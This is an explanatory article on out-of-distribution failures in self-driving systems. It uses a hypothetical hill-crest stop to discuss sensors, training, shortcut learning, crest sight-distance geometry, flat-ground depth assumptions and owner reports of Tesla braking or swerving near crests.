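# Out-of-distribution failures in autonomous driving

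## How a driving system learns what a road looks like

An out-of-distribution failure in autonomous driving is a mistake that a self-driving car makes because the scene in front of it is unlike those in its training data. For example, a car climbing a steep city street in clear weather might brake and stop near the top, where its front camera records only sky above the edge of the tarmac. Nothing is blocking the street, which continues down the far side, and a human driver would have driven over the top without thinking about it.

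The scene is hypothetical. Explaining a stop like it requires some knowledge of what data the car's sensors provide and how its software learned to associate a certain kind of image with braking.

### Sensors and maps

A camera records enough colour and fine detail for software to read signs and traffic lights, but the image is flat, so the software has to estimate distance. Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser light. Radar measures the speed of moving objects using radio waves, which get through heavy rain, fog and dust.

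Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, equips its cars with cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless service at scale. Tesla is betting that they are. Its Cybercab robotaxi has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

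Waymo's cars also carry a high-definition map, a detailed stored map of lanes, kerbs and often road height, which the car compares with what it senses. Waymo treats the map as one more input, which helps in poor visibility and frees the onboard computer to deal with anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. On the hill, a map could matter more than any sensor, because a map that stores road height includes the far slope. Lidar would detect no wall at the top, but its beams couldn't reach the road that the hill hides.

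### One network or several

In a modular system, engineers build separate programs for separate jobs. One finds the cars and pedestrians, another plans a path around them, and a third turns the path into steering and braking. People can read what passes between the programs, which makes faults easier to trace. But somebody has to decide in advance what to pass on. If the record for a vehicle has fields only for its type, speed and turn signal, the planning program gets no other information about that vehicle.

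An end-to-end model is one network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path. Developers compare the planned path with a good one and send the error backwards through every layer, which adjusts even the earliest image processing for driving. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote in a post that the news site Teslarati reported. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a network that already handles images and text, and it often writes out some reasoning before it plans.

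Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end approach. Tesla still used the phrase "end-to-end driving network" when it announced version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software in November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said his company set out to replace both hand-built modules and high-definition maps with a single network, in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast episode from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital.

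Waymo's own design is harder to classify. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components. A fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, for example, this model can still prompt the car to take another route. A decoder then combines the output of both and proposes a path, which a separate validation layer checks before the car follows it. Error signals pass through all three components during training, so this is also an end-to-end model in the broad sense. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that the term describes a way of training and does not specify the architecture.

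Waymo rejects the "pure" version, which has nothing readable between pixels and steering. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that such systems did not meet the company's safety bar. He may be right, though Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favor the company because of its long head start. Understanding AI suggests that both sides exaggerate the difference between their approaches, and notes that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly seamless network includes a "safety expert sub-system".

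All of these are learned driving systems, in which trained networks do some or all of the perceiving and planning, and in all of them a network can misjudge where the road goes. For the car on the hill, the difference between the designs matters mostly after it has stopped. If the system produces readable intermediate outputs, engineers can check whether the car detected an obstacle that wasn't there or detected an open road and stopped anyway. Working out why the car stopped is much harder with a single network.

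### What training rewards

The standard way to train an end-to-end model is to have it imitate human drivers. Developers record people driving, give the model the sensor data from one moment, and have it predict the path the driver took over the next few seconds. A training program measures how far the prediction is from the real path, averages this error over all the recorded moments, and adjusts the network to reduce the average.

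Average error gives little weight to rare events. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a large set of driving logs, about 1.5% of frames show hard braking and about 2.8% show pulling away from rest. Most of the rest show steady cruising in lane. If a model starts with the same error on every frame and its error on the hard-braking frames doubles, the average rises by only 1.5%. An improvement of roughly 1.5% on all the other frames offsets that rise. Training on the average therefore doesn't distinguish between these two changes, although the difference matters to road users.

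Benchmark scores can have the same blind spot. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that adding a training objective for obeying red lights to its research planner cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03% but worsened all six of the planner's average scores, because the benchmark does not count red-light violations. An earlier planner, AD-MLP, did well on a popular test set without needing to perceive the traffic around it. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts that AD-MLP failed on a later benchmark with a smaller share of straight-ahead driving.

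Developers can give rare moments more weight in training. Sudhakar and colleagues gave frames with braking or launching up to 15 times the normal weight and, together with extra training on traffic lights and stop lines, cut the average path error by about a tenth. But they concede that weighting cannot produce a behaviour that the logs lack. Waymo also trains by trial and error in simulation, which widens the range of experience, but only to situations that the simulator generates, so a steep crest missing from both the logs and the simulator would still be missing from training.

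### Out-of-distribution, rare and difficult

A scene is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on. The model may still get it right, but its training gives little assurance that it will. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) expresses a similar idea as a formula. It defines a new scene as a "corner case" when P(x, y) ≈ 0, where x is what the sensor records, y is the correct labels (this patch is road, that patch is a pedestrian), and P is the distribution of the training data. Whether a scene is a corner case therefore depends on the training data, so fog stops being one once foggy recordings are added to the training set.

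Whether a situation is out-of-distribution depends on the system's training data, not on how rare the situation is on the road. An earlier classification listed traffic jams as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that BMW and Daimler had systems that drove only in traffic jams. Common things can also be missing from the data. High-visibility vests are everywhere, but a developer who keeps test cars away from roadworks may have hardly any on record. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training lacked rain and construction zones.

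A situation can be difficult without being out-of-distribution. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car is hard for any driver to avoid, however many examples the training set holds, because the driver has so little time to react.

"Edge case" is an everyday term for a rare situation that a driving system may handle wrongly, whether or not its training data cover it. Koopman would tie the term more strictly to gaps in the training data. The long tail is the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Koopman compares learning about it to learning about a lottery from a million tickets, a sample that will probably not include the grand prize. He adds that a new scene can be made up entirely of familiar things, such as a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car stops and then goes, but if a construction worker is holding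 it, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign.

Schmidt and colleagues divide their corner cases into semantic and covariate changes. In a semantic change, a new kind of object appears in an otherwise familiar scene, such as an aeroplane on the road for a network trained only on ordinary streets. The object's label is missing from the training data, so P(y) ≈ 0. In a covariate change, familiar objects look different, as in fog. Their labels are in the training data, so P(y) > 0, but images like these are not, so P(x) ≈ 0.

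The hill crest is mainly a covariate change, because road and sky are among the first things any driving network learns to label, and only their arrangement is odd. The fit is not perfect, since the standard covariate examples, such as fog, alter the whole picture, whereas a crest moves familiar things to unfamiliar places. According to Schmidt and colleagues, that sort of scene is a corner case only if the network's output depends on where in the picture things usually lie, because a misplaced object can then affect the network like an unknown one. They also distinguish scenes in which the necessary information is missing from the current picture and has to come from earlier frames or prior knowledge. A crest fits this category too, because it hides the road beyond it.

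Whether a crest was out-of-distribution for a particular car therefore depends on the car's training data. Outsiders seldom get to inspect that data, and they cannot answer the question from a video of the stop.

### Shortcuts

A network can also fail on a scene full of familiar things because of shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data rather than on what makes that answer right.

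*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner that learned to treat its car's angle to the lane as a sign that the way was clear. The planner was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, and works from a list of objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could move one object at a time and see how the plan changed. It had learned from a rule-based expert driver that pulls out around roadworks only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data a car at an angle to its lane always had a clear road ahead. The researchers placed the car behind roadworks with oncoming traffic and rotated it by hand. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving despite the traffic.

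Gerstenecker and colleagues also removed the cones from behind a roadworks sign, and the planner then failed to react to the sign. They tested only one planner in one simulator, CARLA, and warn that some of the faults may be specific to it. The method is valuable because changing one input while holding the rest constant is about the only way to demonstrate a shortcut.

The evidence is weaker without that kind of control. *Driving on Registers* (2026) shows a planner called DrivoR approaching a visible traffic light while the part that ranks its candidate paths relies mostly on the rear camera. DrivoR still scored very well on obeying lights. However, *LaWanle* (2026) reports that in a different simulator, DrivoR and the other models it checked ran between 32% and 59% of the red lights they met, in one run each. A shortcut that worked in the first setting and failed in the second would explain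 both results, but there are several other possible explanations.

On the hill, the equivalent might be a network that treats tarmac reaching up to a distant horizon as a sign of an open road. That cue would work almost perfectly on flat ground. This is a guess about a hypothetical car, but engineers could test it in the same way, by changing only the horizon.

### Needless stops and missed hazards

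The car at the crest makes a needless stop, which means it stops or brakes hard where the road is open. The opposite error is a missed hazard, where a car drives on although the road is blocked, closed or dangerous. Given the same information, a system that makes one error less often will usually make the other more often.

Suppose the system estimates a probability p that the road is blocked, a missed hazard does harm M, and a needless stop does harm N. Stopping is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, which means p is greater than N / (M + N). If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1%. Most of its stops near that threshold will be needless, even though the car is working as intended. Raising the threshold would spare passengers some of these stops, but the car would miss more real hazards. An end-to-end model may have no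 explicit threshold, but its training still strikes some balance between missed hazards and needless stops.

Sudhakar and colleagues measured the trade-off at traffic lights. After they changed the training, the share of cases in which the human driver had stayed behind the stop line but the planned path crossed it fell from 7.3% to 6.8%. Planned stops at green lights where the human had driven on rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, and no car acted on the plans, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the trade-off than as an estimate of its size.

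Better information can improve both figures at once, which is the argument for extra sensors, maps and more varied training data. Unfamiliar scenes can worsen both, because the estimate of p is unreliable there. Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations.

### With and without a driver

What happens after the mistake depends on whether someone in the car is supervising. Under driver assistance, a person watches the road, stays responsible and can overrule the software at any moment. In driverless operation, nobody on board has that job, though the company may offer remote assistance, in which staff advise the car from a distance.

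Tesla operates both supervised and driverless cars, so its name alone does not show which kind a case involves. The software in its customers' cars still needs a supervising driver. Its robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles without one by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek; Waymo gives its own total as more than 200 million. Tesla's robotaxis keep to parts of six metropolitan areas and mostly to slower roads. Limits like these make up a system's operational design domain, the places and conditions in which it is meant to drive. People set this domain deliberately, but nobody sets the limits of what the training data covers, so a steep street can easily be within the domain but outside the training data.

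Supervision also affects which failures people find out about. If the car hesitates at the crest and the driver presses the accelerator, the trip continues and nobody may recognize the failure. Waymo argues that human supervision can hide problems with new situations in this way. If the driver's seat is empty, the car stays where it stopped, and someone behind it will probably film it.

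## Why a hill crest can look like the end of the road

The slope of a street and the height of a camera are enough to calculate how much road is in the camera's view near the top of a hill, without any logs or video from the car. The calculation shows how little of the road was in view, but not how the software interpreted the view.

### A sharp crest

Suppose a street climbs at 25%, rising 1 m for every 4 m of horizontal distance, and then turns level at a sharp edge. Some real streets have steeper sections. Baldwin Street in Dunedin, New Zealand, holds the Guinness record for steepest street, with a grade of 34.8% over 10 m, and Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh has a claimed grade of 37% over about 6 m.

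Put the camera at h = 1.5 m above the road, and let θ be the angle between the uphill surface and the surface beyond the crest. Here θ is 14°, since tan θ = 0.25. A straight line from the camera to the edge makes an angle with the uphill road whose tangent is h/d, where d is the distance to the edge. While that angle is smaller than θ, the line passes above the far road and none of its surface is in view. The two angles become equal at

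d = h / tan θ = 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 m.

If the far side descends at 25% instead of running level, θ doubles to 28°, tan θ is 0.53, and the road stays hidden until the camera is 2.8 m from the edge. If the camera is 2 m behind the front bumper, the bumper is about 80 cm from the edge when the far slope comes into view.

A lidar on the roof, 2 m up, does only slightly better. It can see the level road from 8 m before the crest and the descending road from 3.75 m. To see the descending road from 20 m away, a sensor would have to be almost 11 m above the street.

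To work out where all this appears in the image, we assume that the camera's axis is parallel to the road under the car, so that on a flat road the horizon crosses the middle of the image.

| Camera to crest | Crest edge, below the camera's axis | Level road beyond | 25% downgrade beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.3° | hidden | hidden |
| 10 m | 8.5° | hidden | hidden |
| 6 m | 14.0° | about to appear | hidden |
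| 3 m | 26.6° | in view | hidden |

On a long flat street, tarmac 20 m away also appears 4.3° below the axis, and tarmac 100 m away appears 0.9° below it. The band of the image between the axis and 4.3° below it therefore contains all the road from 20 m to the horizon, along with most of the traffic that matters to a driver. On the hill, the same band shows only what is tall enough to be seen over the crest. From 20 m back, the line of sight over the edge rises at almost 10°, so a car 1.5 m tall is hidden if it is on level road more than about 9 m past the edge. Unless there are tall buildings, trees or another hill behind the crest, the band fills with sky. As the car climbs, the edge moves lower in the image and the sky extends down with it.

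The camera image contains the least road just before the far side of the hill appears. When the car is 3 m from a crest with a descending far side, a camera that covers 25° above and below its axis records no road. The far slope stays out of view because it is at least 28° below the axis until the car starts to tip over the crest.

All of this holds for any camera at that height, but the effect on a network is an inference. A network trained mostly on flat streets would have learned to predict road in rows that now contain sky, so the image would be unlike its training data. A developer that tests in San Francisco has presumably recorded many crests, and this one may not be unusual for its network.

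### A rounded crest

Road builders usually round off the crest. *Vertical Curves*, a page of the Texas Department of Transportation's design manual, describes the standard shape as a simple parabola of length L that joins two grades. A is the difference between the grades in percent, so a 25% climb followed by a 25% descent gives A = 50.

Engineers choose L to provide enough sight distance, which for a car's sensors means the length of road surface visible ahead from the sensor's height. The formula for a crest, as the University of Idaho gives it, is

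L = A × S² / (100 × (√(2h₁) + √(2h₂))²),

where S is the sight distance, h₁ is the height of the driver's eyes and h₂ is the height of the object that the driver has to see. Setting h₂ to zero makes the road surface itself the object, and the formula shrinks to S = √(200hL/A). The Idaho page works in feet, but any unit of length will do, and the Government of British Columbia's *Vertical (parabolic) curves* gives an equivalent version in metres. For a curve of 20 m, a camera at 1.5 m and A = 50, S is √120, or about 11 m. The roof lidar gets 12.6 m.

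The formula holds only when S is no longer than L, as it is here. For curves shorter than about 6 m between these grades, the formula for the road surface is S = L/2 + 100h/A. When L is zero, this gives 3 m, close to the 2.8 m for a sharp edge. The two differ slightly because highway formulas treat slopes as small angles, which is a fair approximation on a highway but less accurate on a street like this.

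Once the car is on a rounded crest, the 11 m of visible road moves forward with it. After about 9 m, the line of sight reaches the end of the curve, and the whole descent comes into view at once. The driver (or the network) therefore gets more warning than at a sharp edge, but has a short view for longer.

This hill would not meet modern highway design standards. California's manual, according to a National Academies comparison of design rules, requires 125 feet (38 m) of stopping sight distance at 20 miles per hour, measured from a driver's eye 3.5 feet above the road to an object half a foot high. With those numbers and A = 50, the crest formula requires a curve about 180 m long, nine times the length assumed here.

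### Free, occupied and unknown

Lidar cannot show whether there is a road past the crest, because beams that pass over it return no light unless they hit something within range.

Mobile robots have the same problem with ditches and ledges, and a useful way to handle it is to record which space the robot has not observed. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (Hines, Stepanas et al., 2020) describes the mapping system of robots that competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in tunnels and caves run by a US military research agency. The software divides the space around the robot into cubes 10 cm across, all of which start as unobserved. When a lidar beam returns, the software marks the cubes along its path as free and the cube where it ended as occupied. Cubes that an edge hides from the lidar stay unobserved, a separate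 state from free and occupied.

A cliff and a descending road would both produce a missing lidar return. To handle this, Hines and colleagues draw a "virtual surface" along the bottom of the space known to be free. The real ground must lie at or below that surface, so it represents the gentlest slope that could be there. If that slope is too steep, the robot keeps off. Otherwise it approaches, and the virtual surface steepens until the lidar detects real ground or the slope becomes too steep. In one cave test, the robot's planner initially drew a path straight off a rock cliff, but dropped it when the robot got closer and the virtual surface grew too steep. The method depends on a slow approach and a sensor near the front of the vehicle with a good downward view.

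Treating unseen ground as either a drop-off or free space causes errors. *STEP* (2023), which reports on another system from the same contest, found that treating gaps in the lidar data as drop-offs produced many false alarms. One occurred when a robot turned out of a narrow passage into a room and its lidar had not yet covered the floor. The team then treated a gap as a drop-off only after the robot had scanned the area from different positions and for long enough. *RAMP* (2022) shows the opposite mistake, in which software marked a hilltop as free space although the lidar could detect neither its surface nor the rocks on it. In a car, the first mistake would cause a needless stop and the second could cause a missed hazard.

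Adding a second sensor at about the same height doesn't help much, because the hill blocks both. If a camera, a lidar and a radar all detect nothing beyond the crest, the hill may be blocking all three. Software that counts their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence for a drop will overestimate the probability of one.

Data recorded from another viewpoint helps reveal terrain that a vehicle's own sensors miss. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports that quarries were hard to detect from a robot's own sensors but plain in overhead lidar data. At another site, a planner limited to the robot's local view led the robot up an embankment because the flat ground beyond was hidden, and the robot came dangerously close to water. The planner that used overhead data went around. A high-definition map with road heights helps a car in the same way. It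 makes a cliff in the middle of a city street a very unlikely explanation for missing lidar returns, though it can't rule out recent changes such as a stalled van or a new hole.

It is much less clear how an end-to-end model represents areas it cannot see. Imitation training doesn't require the network to distinguish between a road that ends and one that is hidden from view, but it may learn to do so if its training data includes enough hill crests.

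### Why slowing is right and stopping is wrong

A hidden road does call for some caution. The distance needed to stop, following a formula sheet from SUNY Poly, a New York engineering college, is the distance covered while reacting plus the distance covered while braking. In metric form it is

vt + v² / (2(a ± gG)),

where v is speed, t is reaction time, a is the braking deceleration on level ground, g is gravity (9.8 m/s²) and G is the grade as a fraction. Gravity helps on the way up, hence the plus sign, and works against the brakes on the way down. On a 25% grade it adds or removes about 2.5 m/s².

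With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking at 5 m/s², a car climbing at 50 km/h needs about 20 m to stop. At the rounded crest it has 11 m of road in view, of which about 9 m lies ahead of the bumper. Because it may have to brake on the far slope, it can stop within the visible road only from about 20 km/h or less. At the sharp crest, the bumper is only 80 cm from the edge when the far slope appears. To stop before the edge, the car must arrive at no more than about 5 km/h, or walking pace. Both speeds are pessimistic, since they allow for a stationary hazard that is too low to show above the edge and is exactly where the view ends.

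Both speeds are above zero, however. A car that halts 20 m short of the crest can get a better view only by driving forward. A hidden stretch of mapped street is about as likely to be blocked as a similar stretch in plain view, so the crest is no reason to raise the estimate of p in the earlier threshold. The car still has reason to arrive slowly enough to react if the road turns out to be blocked.

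Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated almost exactly this situation in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*. Their car approaches a crest at 14 m/s (50 km/h), with a target speed of 15 m/s. Its view ahead shrinks from 50 m to 15 m and stays there because the arc of the road hides what lies beyond. At 15 m/s, with the planner's delay of 0.2 seconds and maximum braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 25.5 m to stop. They ran three versions of the planner, once with an empty road beyond the crest and once with a stationary vehicle hidden there.

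The version that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and could not stop in time for the vehicle. Another version had a safety filter, a separate check that the car could always stop for something just out of view. The filter did nothing for about two seconds, then triggered emergency braking whether or not anything was there. If the road was empty, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The proposed version includes the hidden region in its planning from the start. It assumes that nothing will appear but only considers plans that leave a safe way to stop, so it slowed down early and never needed the filter.

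The filtered car braked hard at an empty crest because one part of its software planned without regard to a rule that another part enforced. To a bystander or in a video, the car would look as if it had mistaken the sky for a wall. However, Nyberg and colleagues gave the simulated car perfect perception of everything in its line of sight and told it the shape of the road in advance. They simulated only a single lane, so the result doesn't show how often real cars do this, but it does show that hard braking at a crest need not involve any misreading of the image.

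### The flat-ground assumption

There is a more direct way for a crest to mislead a camera. A single image contains no distances, and the cheapest way to recover them is to assume that the ground is flat. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, write the rule as

Z = fY / y,

where Z is the distance to an object, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, Y is the camera's height, and y is how far below the centre of the image the object meets the ground. With f = 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m up, an object whose base is 75 pixels below the centre is 20 m away.

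The rule is sensitive to pitch, the camera's tilt up or down. If the software's pitch estimate is off by one degree, the 20 m estimate becomes about 16 m or 26 m, depending on the direction of the error. A change in the road's slope ahead of the car has much the same effect, because the surface under the distant object is not in line with the surface under the wheels.

MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from images, apparently learned to judge how far away an object is from the position of its base in the image and to disregard its size, which works only on flat ground. Van Dijk and de Croon found this by pasting cars into pictures from KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the network's distance estimate grew roughly as it should. When they shrank the car but left its base in place, the estimate did not change.

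The network only partly accounted for changes in pitch. Across ordinary KITTI images, a shift in the true horizon appeared in its depth map at 0.60 of its real size. When the researchers simulated pitch changes of up to 2 or 3° by cropping the images at different heights, the figure was 0.71. The crest of a 25% grade involves a pitch change of 14° or more.

This suggests one way a crest might look like an obstacle. From 20 m back, the line where tarmac meets sky appears exactly where the base of a wall 20 m away would appear on flat ground. The study also found that MonoDepth relied on a strong edge at the point of ground contact to detect obstacles, and a skyline is a strong edge. But this explanation is an inference from one old network that nobody tested on crests. Almost every outdoor driving image contains sky, so networks trained on such images have many examples from which to learn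 that sky is far away. MonoDepth also failed to detect a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road, so an edge alone was not always enough.

### Slopes in lane and depth research

Lane detection has relied even more explicitly on the assumption that the ground is flat. The traditional method, inverse perspective mapping, stretches the camera image into a view from above, which is accurate only if the road is flat. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that on hills the lane lines in the top view spread apart or close in, which can mislead the software that plans the car's path. A similar error may have affected a Tesla whose owner, in the 2016 forum thread *Autopilot swerving on freeway with distinct lane markings!*, relayed the company's explanation that the car "lost the lane due to the hill".

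Researchers have been trying for years to remove the assumption that the road is flat. *SUPER* (2020) estimated the slope along with the lanes, using a simple road model that, according to the paper, is unsuitable where slopes change frequently. *3D-LaneNet* (2018) used a network to estimate lanes directly in three dimensions and compared it with a version that assumed a flat road. On synthetic roads with hills, the network scored 0.952 for average precision, where 1 is perfect, and the flat-road version scored 0.566. On real recordings, the flat-road assumption made the error at long range four times larger.

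More recent systems estimate the height of the road at each point on a grid. *SC-Lane* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses several possible slopes for each spot on the ground and looks up the part of the image where the road would appear under each one. For a steep uphill slope, that part of the image may be sky. The training therefore penalises the network for assigning confidence to a slope that would place the road outside the ground area of the image. This is meant to prevent the network from confusing sky with road and predicting a climb where there is none.

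The system learned road heights from lidar points pooled over a drive, so its training labels can include stretches of road that an image does not show. The network may therefore learn to predict the far side of a hill from the near side. These predictions could be useful at ordinary crests but wrong when a crest is unusual.

Boo, Joung and colleagues (2026) point out in *HSDF-Lane* that a few candidate slopes leave gaps that widen with distance. They instead sample densely at many heights, but only up to a maximum slope that the designers set in advance. The search would not cover a road steeper than that.

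*Gamma-from-Mono* (Elazab, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in single-camera depth networks, which tend to smooth over bumps and underestimate slopes, partly because plain tarmac has so little texture. Standard depth scores barely reflect this error, because flattening a small bump changes the measured depth far less than misplacing a tree does, even if the bump matters more to the car. The paper's network instead predicts a single road plane and, for every pixel, the ratio of height above that plane to distance from the camera, which makes small height errors count. At a crest, one plane can match only one of the two slopes, so the ratios would have to account for the other.

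Some recent work still assumes flat ground. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) sketches a way to predict a slope for each pixel but leaves it untested, on the grounds that a flat road is a reasonable assumption for most driving "within some distance". Because the assumption is reasonable for most driving, a weakness at crests could go unnoticed. *GLane3D* (2025) also projects the image onto flat ground, yet reports good results on the uphill and downhill scenes of a standard lane benchmark. A flat projection at one stage therefore need not make the whole system fail on slopes if later stages learn to correct it.

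Vision-language models, the basis of vision-language-action models, can carry a similar bias. In most photographs, things farther away appear higher up. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the depth questions in existing tests by whether this rule gave the right answer. In one test, the rule worked for 81% of the questions and failed for 11%. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with extra training on 2 million spatial examples got 60.9% right where the rule worked and 24.0% where it failed.

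Min and colleagues then built a synthetic tunnel in which objects could sit on the floor, walls or ceiling, so that height in the image no longer indicated distance. The original Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.776 on arrangements that fitted the rule and 0.360 on those that broke it, where guessing would score 0.5. After the extra training, another model, NVILA-Lite, almost closed the gap on one of the photographic tests (97.2% against 93.8%), but a gap of nearly 20 points remained on the other.

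A crest abruptly breaks the link between height in the image and distance. The image shows tarmac 20 m away just below the edge and open sky just above it, where a flat street would show tarmac at 21 m. A driving model built on one of these networks could plausibly inherit the bias and make errors there. But Min and colleagues asked about pairs of objects in general images and did not test driving. Further training on road scenes could also weaken or strengthen the bias.

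## Reported cases of misread roads

The car on the steep street is a hypothetical example. There appears to be no documented case of a driverless car stopping at a hill crest because its software misclassified the sky as the end of the road. The closest real reports involve Teslas with driver assistance that swerved or braked near the tops of hills with a person behind the wheel. Nearly all of these reports come from the drivers themselves.

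### Swerving at crests

In April 2016, the owner of a 2015 Tesla Model S reported in the forum thread *Autopilot swerving on freeway with distinct lane markings!* that the car had suddenly swerved left as it came over a rise on a freeway. Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was steering, and the owner believed the car would have hit a truck if nobody had pulled the wheel back. According to the owner, Tesla staff reviewed the car's logs and the dashcam video, then explained by phone that the car had lost the lane at the hill and was following a vehicle ahead that appeared to be to the left, so it treated the road as curving left. They also thought the truck had come alongside too quickly for the sensors to register it.

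If that is right, the crest only hid the lane markings, and the car swerved because the software relied on the vehicle ahead instead. A vehicle ahead is usually a good guide to where the lane goes, but not when a hill distorts its apparent position.

This is the most informative of the crest reports because it is the only one that draws on a car's logs, though it is still one person's summary of a phone call. Another forum member watched the video and saw only a minor shift within the lane. The owner agreed that the video showed nothing alarming, but said that a swerve feels much worse in the car than it looks on a dashcam, and that the car had stayed in its lane only because of the correction.

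Another driver in the thread had noticed that Autopilot consistently pulled one way at crests, even small ones, and the opposite way at the bottom of dips. The flat-ground assumption could produce that reversal, because it makes the lane lines seem too close together at a crest and too far apart in a dip. If the software relied more on one line than on the other, the car would drift away from that line at a crest and towards it in a dip. This explanation fits the driver's description, but nobody in the thread tested it.

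Several owners proposed having the car hold its course briefly until the lines came back into view. The title of a later thread, *Wow. After 100k mi of Ap1 then Ap2 driving*, credited software update 10.4 with finally steering straight over a crest. The owner of an older Model X that "always tries to run into oncoming traffic" at the top of one steep hill replied, fearing that the fix was only for newer Autopilot hardware. Another member confirmed that all 409 cars with the update on TeslaFi, a service that tracks Teslas, had the newer hardware. The thread is decent evidence that some drivers noticed an improvement, but it contains no measurements and no statement from Tesla about what had changed.

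### Braking at crests

Later complaints are mostly about braking. Several websites republish complaints that car owners file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which does not verify them first. According to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11483916* (2022), a 2021 Model 3 on Autopilot braked at full power from highway speed on 11 September 2022 as it came over a crest on an empty stretch of Interstate 5. The day was sunny and 98°F, and the owner had noticed mirages on the road. The owner also wrote that earlier versions of the software, which used radar, did not brake like this. The crest, the mirages and the loss of radar are all possible causes, and one incident isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

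Two more complaints from the same month mention hills. The driver in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11484437* (2022) reported at least three sharp slowdowns on a 2,000-mile trip and wrote that the problem had occurred "a couple times while cresting a hill". In *NHTSA Complaint #11486325*, the owner of a 2019 Model 3 said the car braked needlessly more than ten times on a round trip between Iowa and South Dakota, most often near the crests of hills.

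It is reasonable to suspect from this evidence that crests triggered the braking, but neither driver recorded how many crests the car had crossed without braking. On a rolling highway, a car is near a crest for much of the trip, so even random braking would often happen near one.

The numbers in owners' reports can also be unreliable. *NHTSA Complaint #11551889* describes a 2019 Model 3 in Colorado that slowed "by 22mph from 75 to 58 mph" in two to four seconds while cresting a hill, but the difference between those speeds is 17 mph. Depending on which figures are right, the car slowed at 1.9 to 4.9 m/s², which ranges from moderate to firm braking.

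Some slowdowns on hills may have nothing to do with the camera. In *Losing Cruise Control in the Tesla*, way0utwest (2021) wrote that their Model Y dropped out of cruise control at night on short, steep hills and often slowed as it came over the top. A reader replied that the cruise control in a much less computerised car had also switched off on a long, steep climb.

None of these drivers reported that the car stopped completely. NHTSA found the same in a wider set of complaints when it closed an investigation of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

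In 2022, one owner reported that a Model S and a Model X running a test version of Full Self-Driving braked from 55 mph to a full stop at the same place every time, as though the road ended there. The family's Model 3, which had the standard software, drove through the same spot normally. The owner suspected a mapping error and didn't mention a hill. This comparison is closer to a controlled test than any other case here, although the Model 3 was also a different kind of car. The test software probably caused the stops, but the comparison doesn't show what it got wrong.

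Braking at a crest can also be correct when it looks needless. In a clip from August 2026, a Tesla on Full Self-Driving slowed near the top of a hill before its driver could see anything ahead, and turkeys were standing in the road. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Spotted Turkeys Over a Hill Before the Driver Could*, a post on a vendor's blog, speculates about radar and predictive modelling. A simpler possibility is that a camera at the top of the windscreen had the turkeys in view sooner because it is slightly higher than the driver's eyes. The car may also have been slowing for the crest itself. If the turkeys had left the road a few seconds earlier, the driver might have reported the same braking as a fault.

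### Warnings about hills in owners' manuals

Manufacturers warn drivers about hills. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings*, from the Model 3 manual, lists "Driving on hills" among the conditions in which Autosteer is "particularly unlikely to operate as intended". For cruise control, it lists roads with "sharp curves or significant changes in elevation". Tesla's newer *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, for the Cybertruck, applies that phrase to the self-driving features in general. It also warns that cruise control may slow the car for objects that "either do not exist, or are not in your lane of travel".

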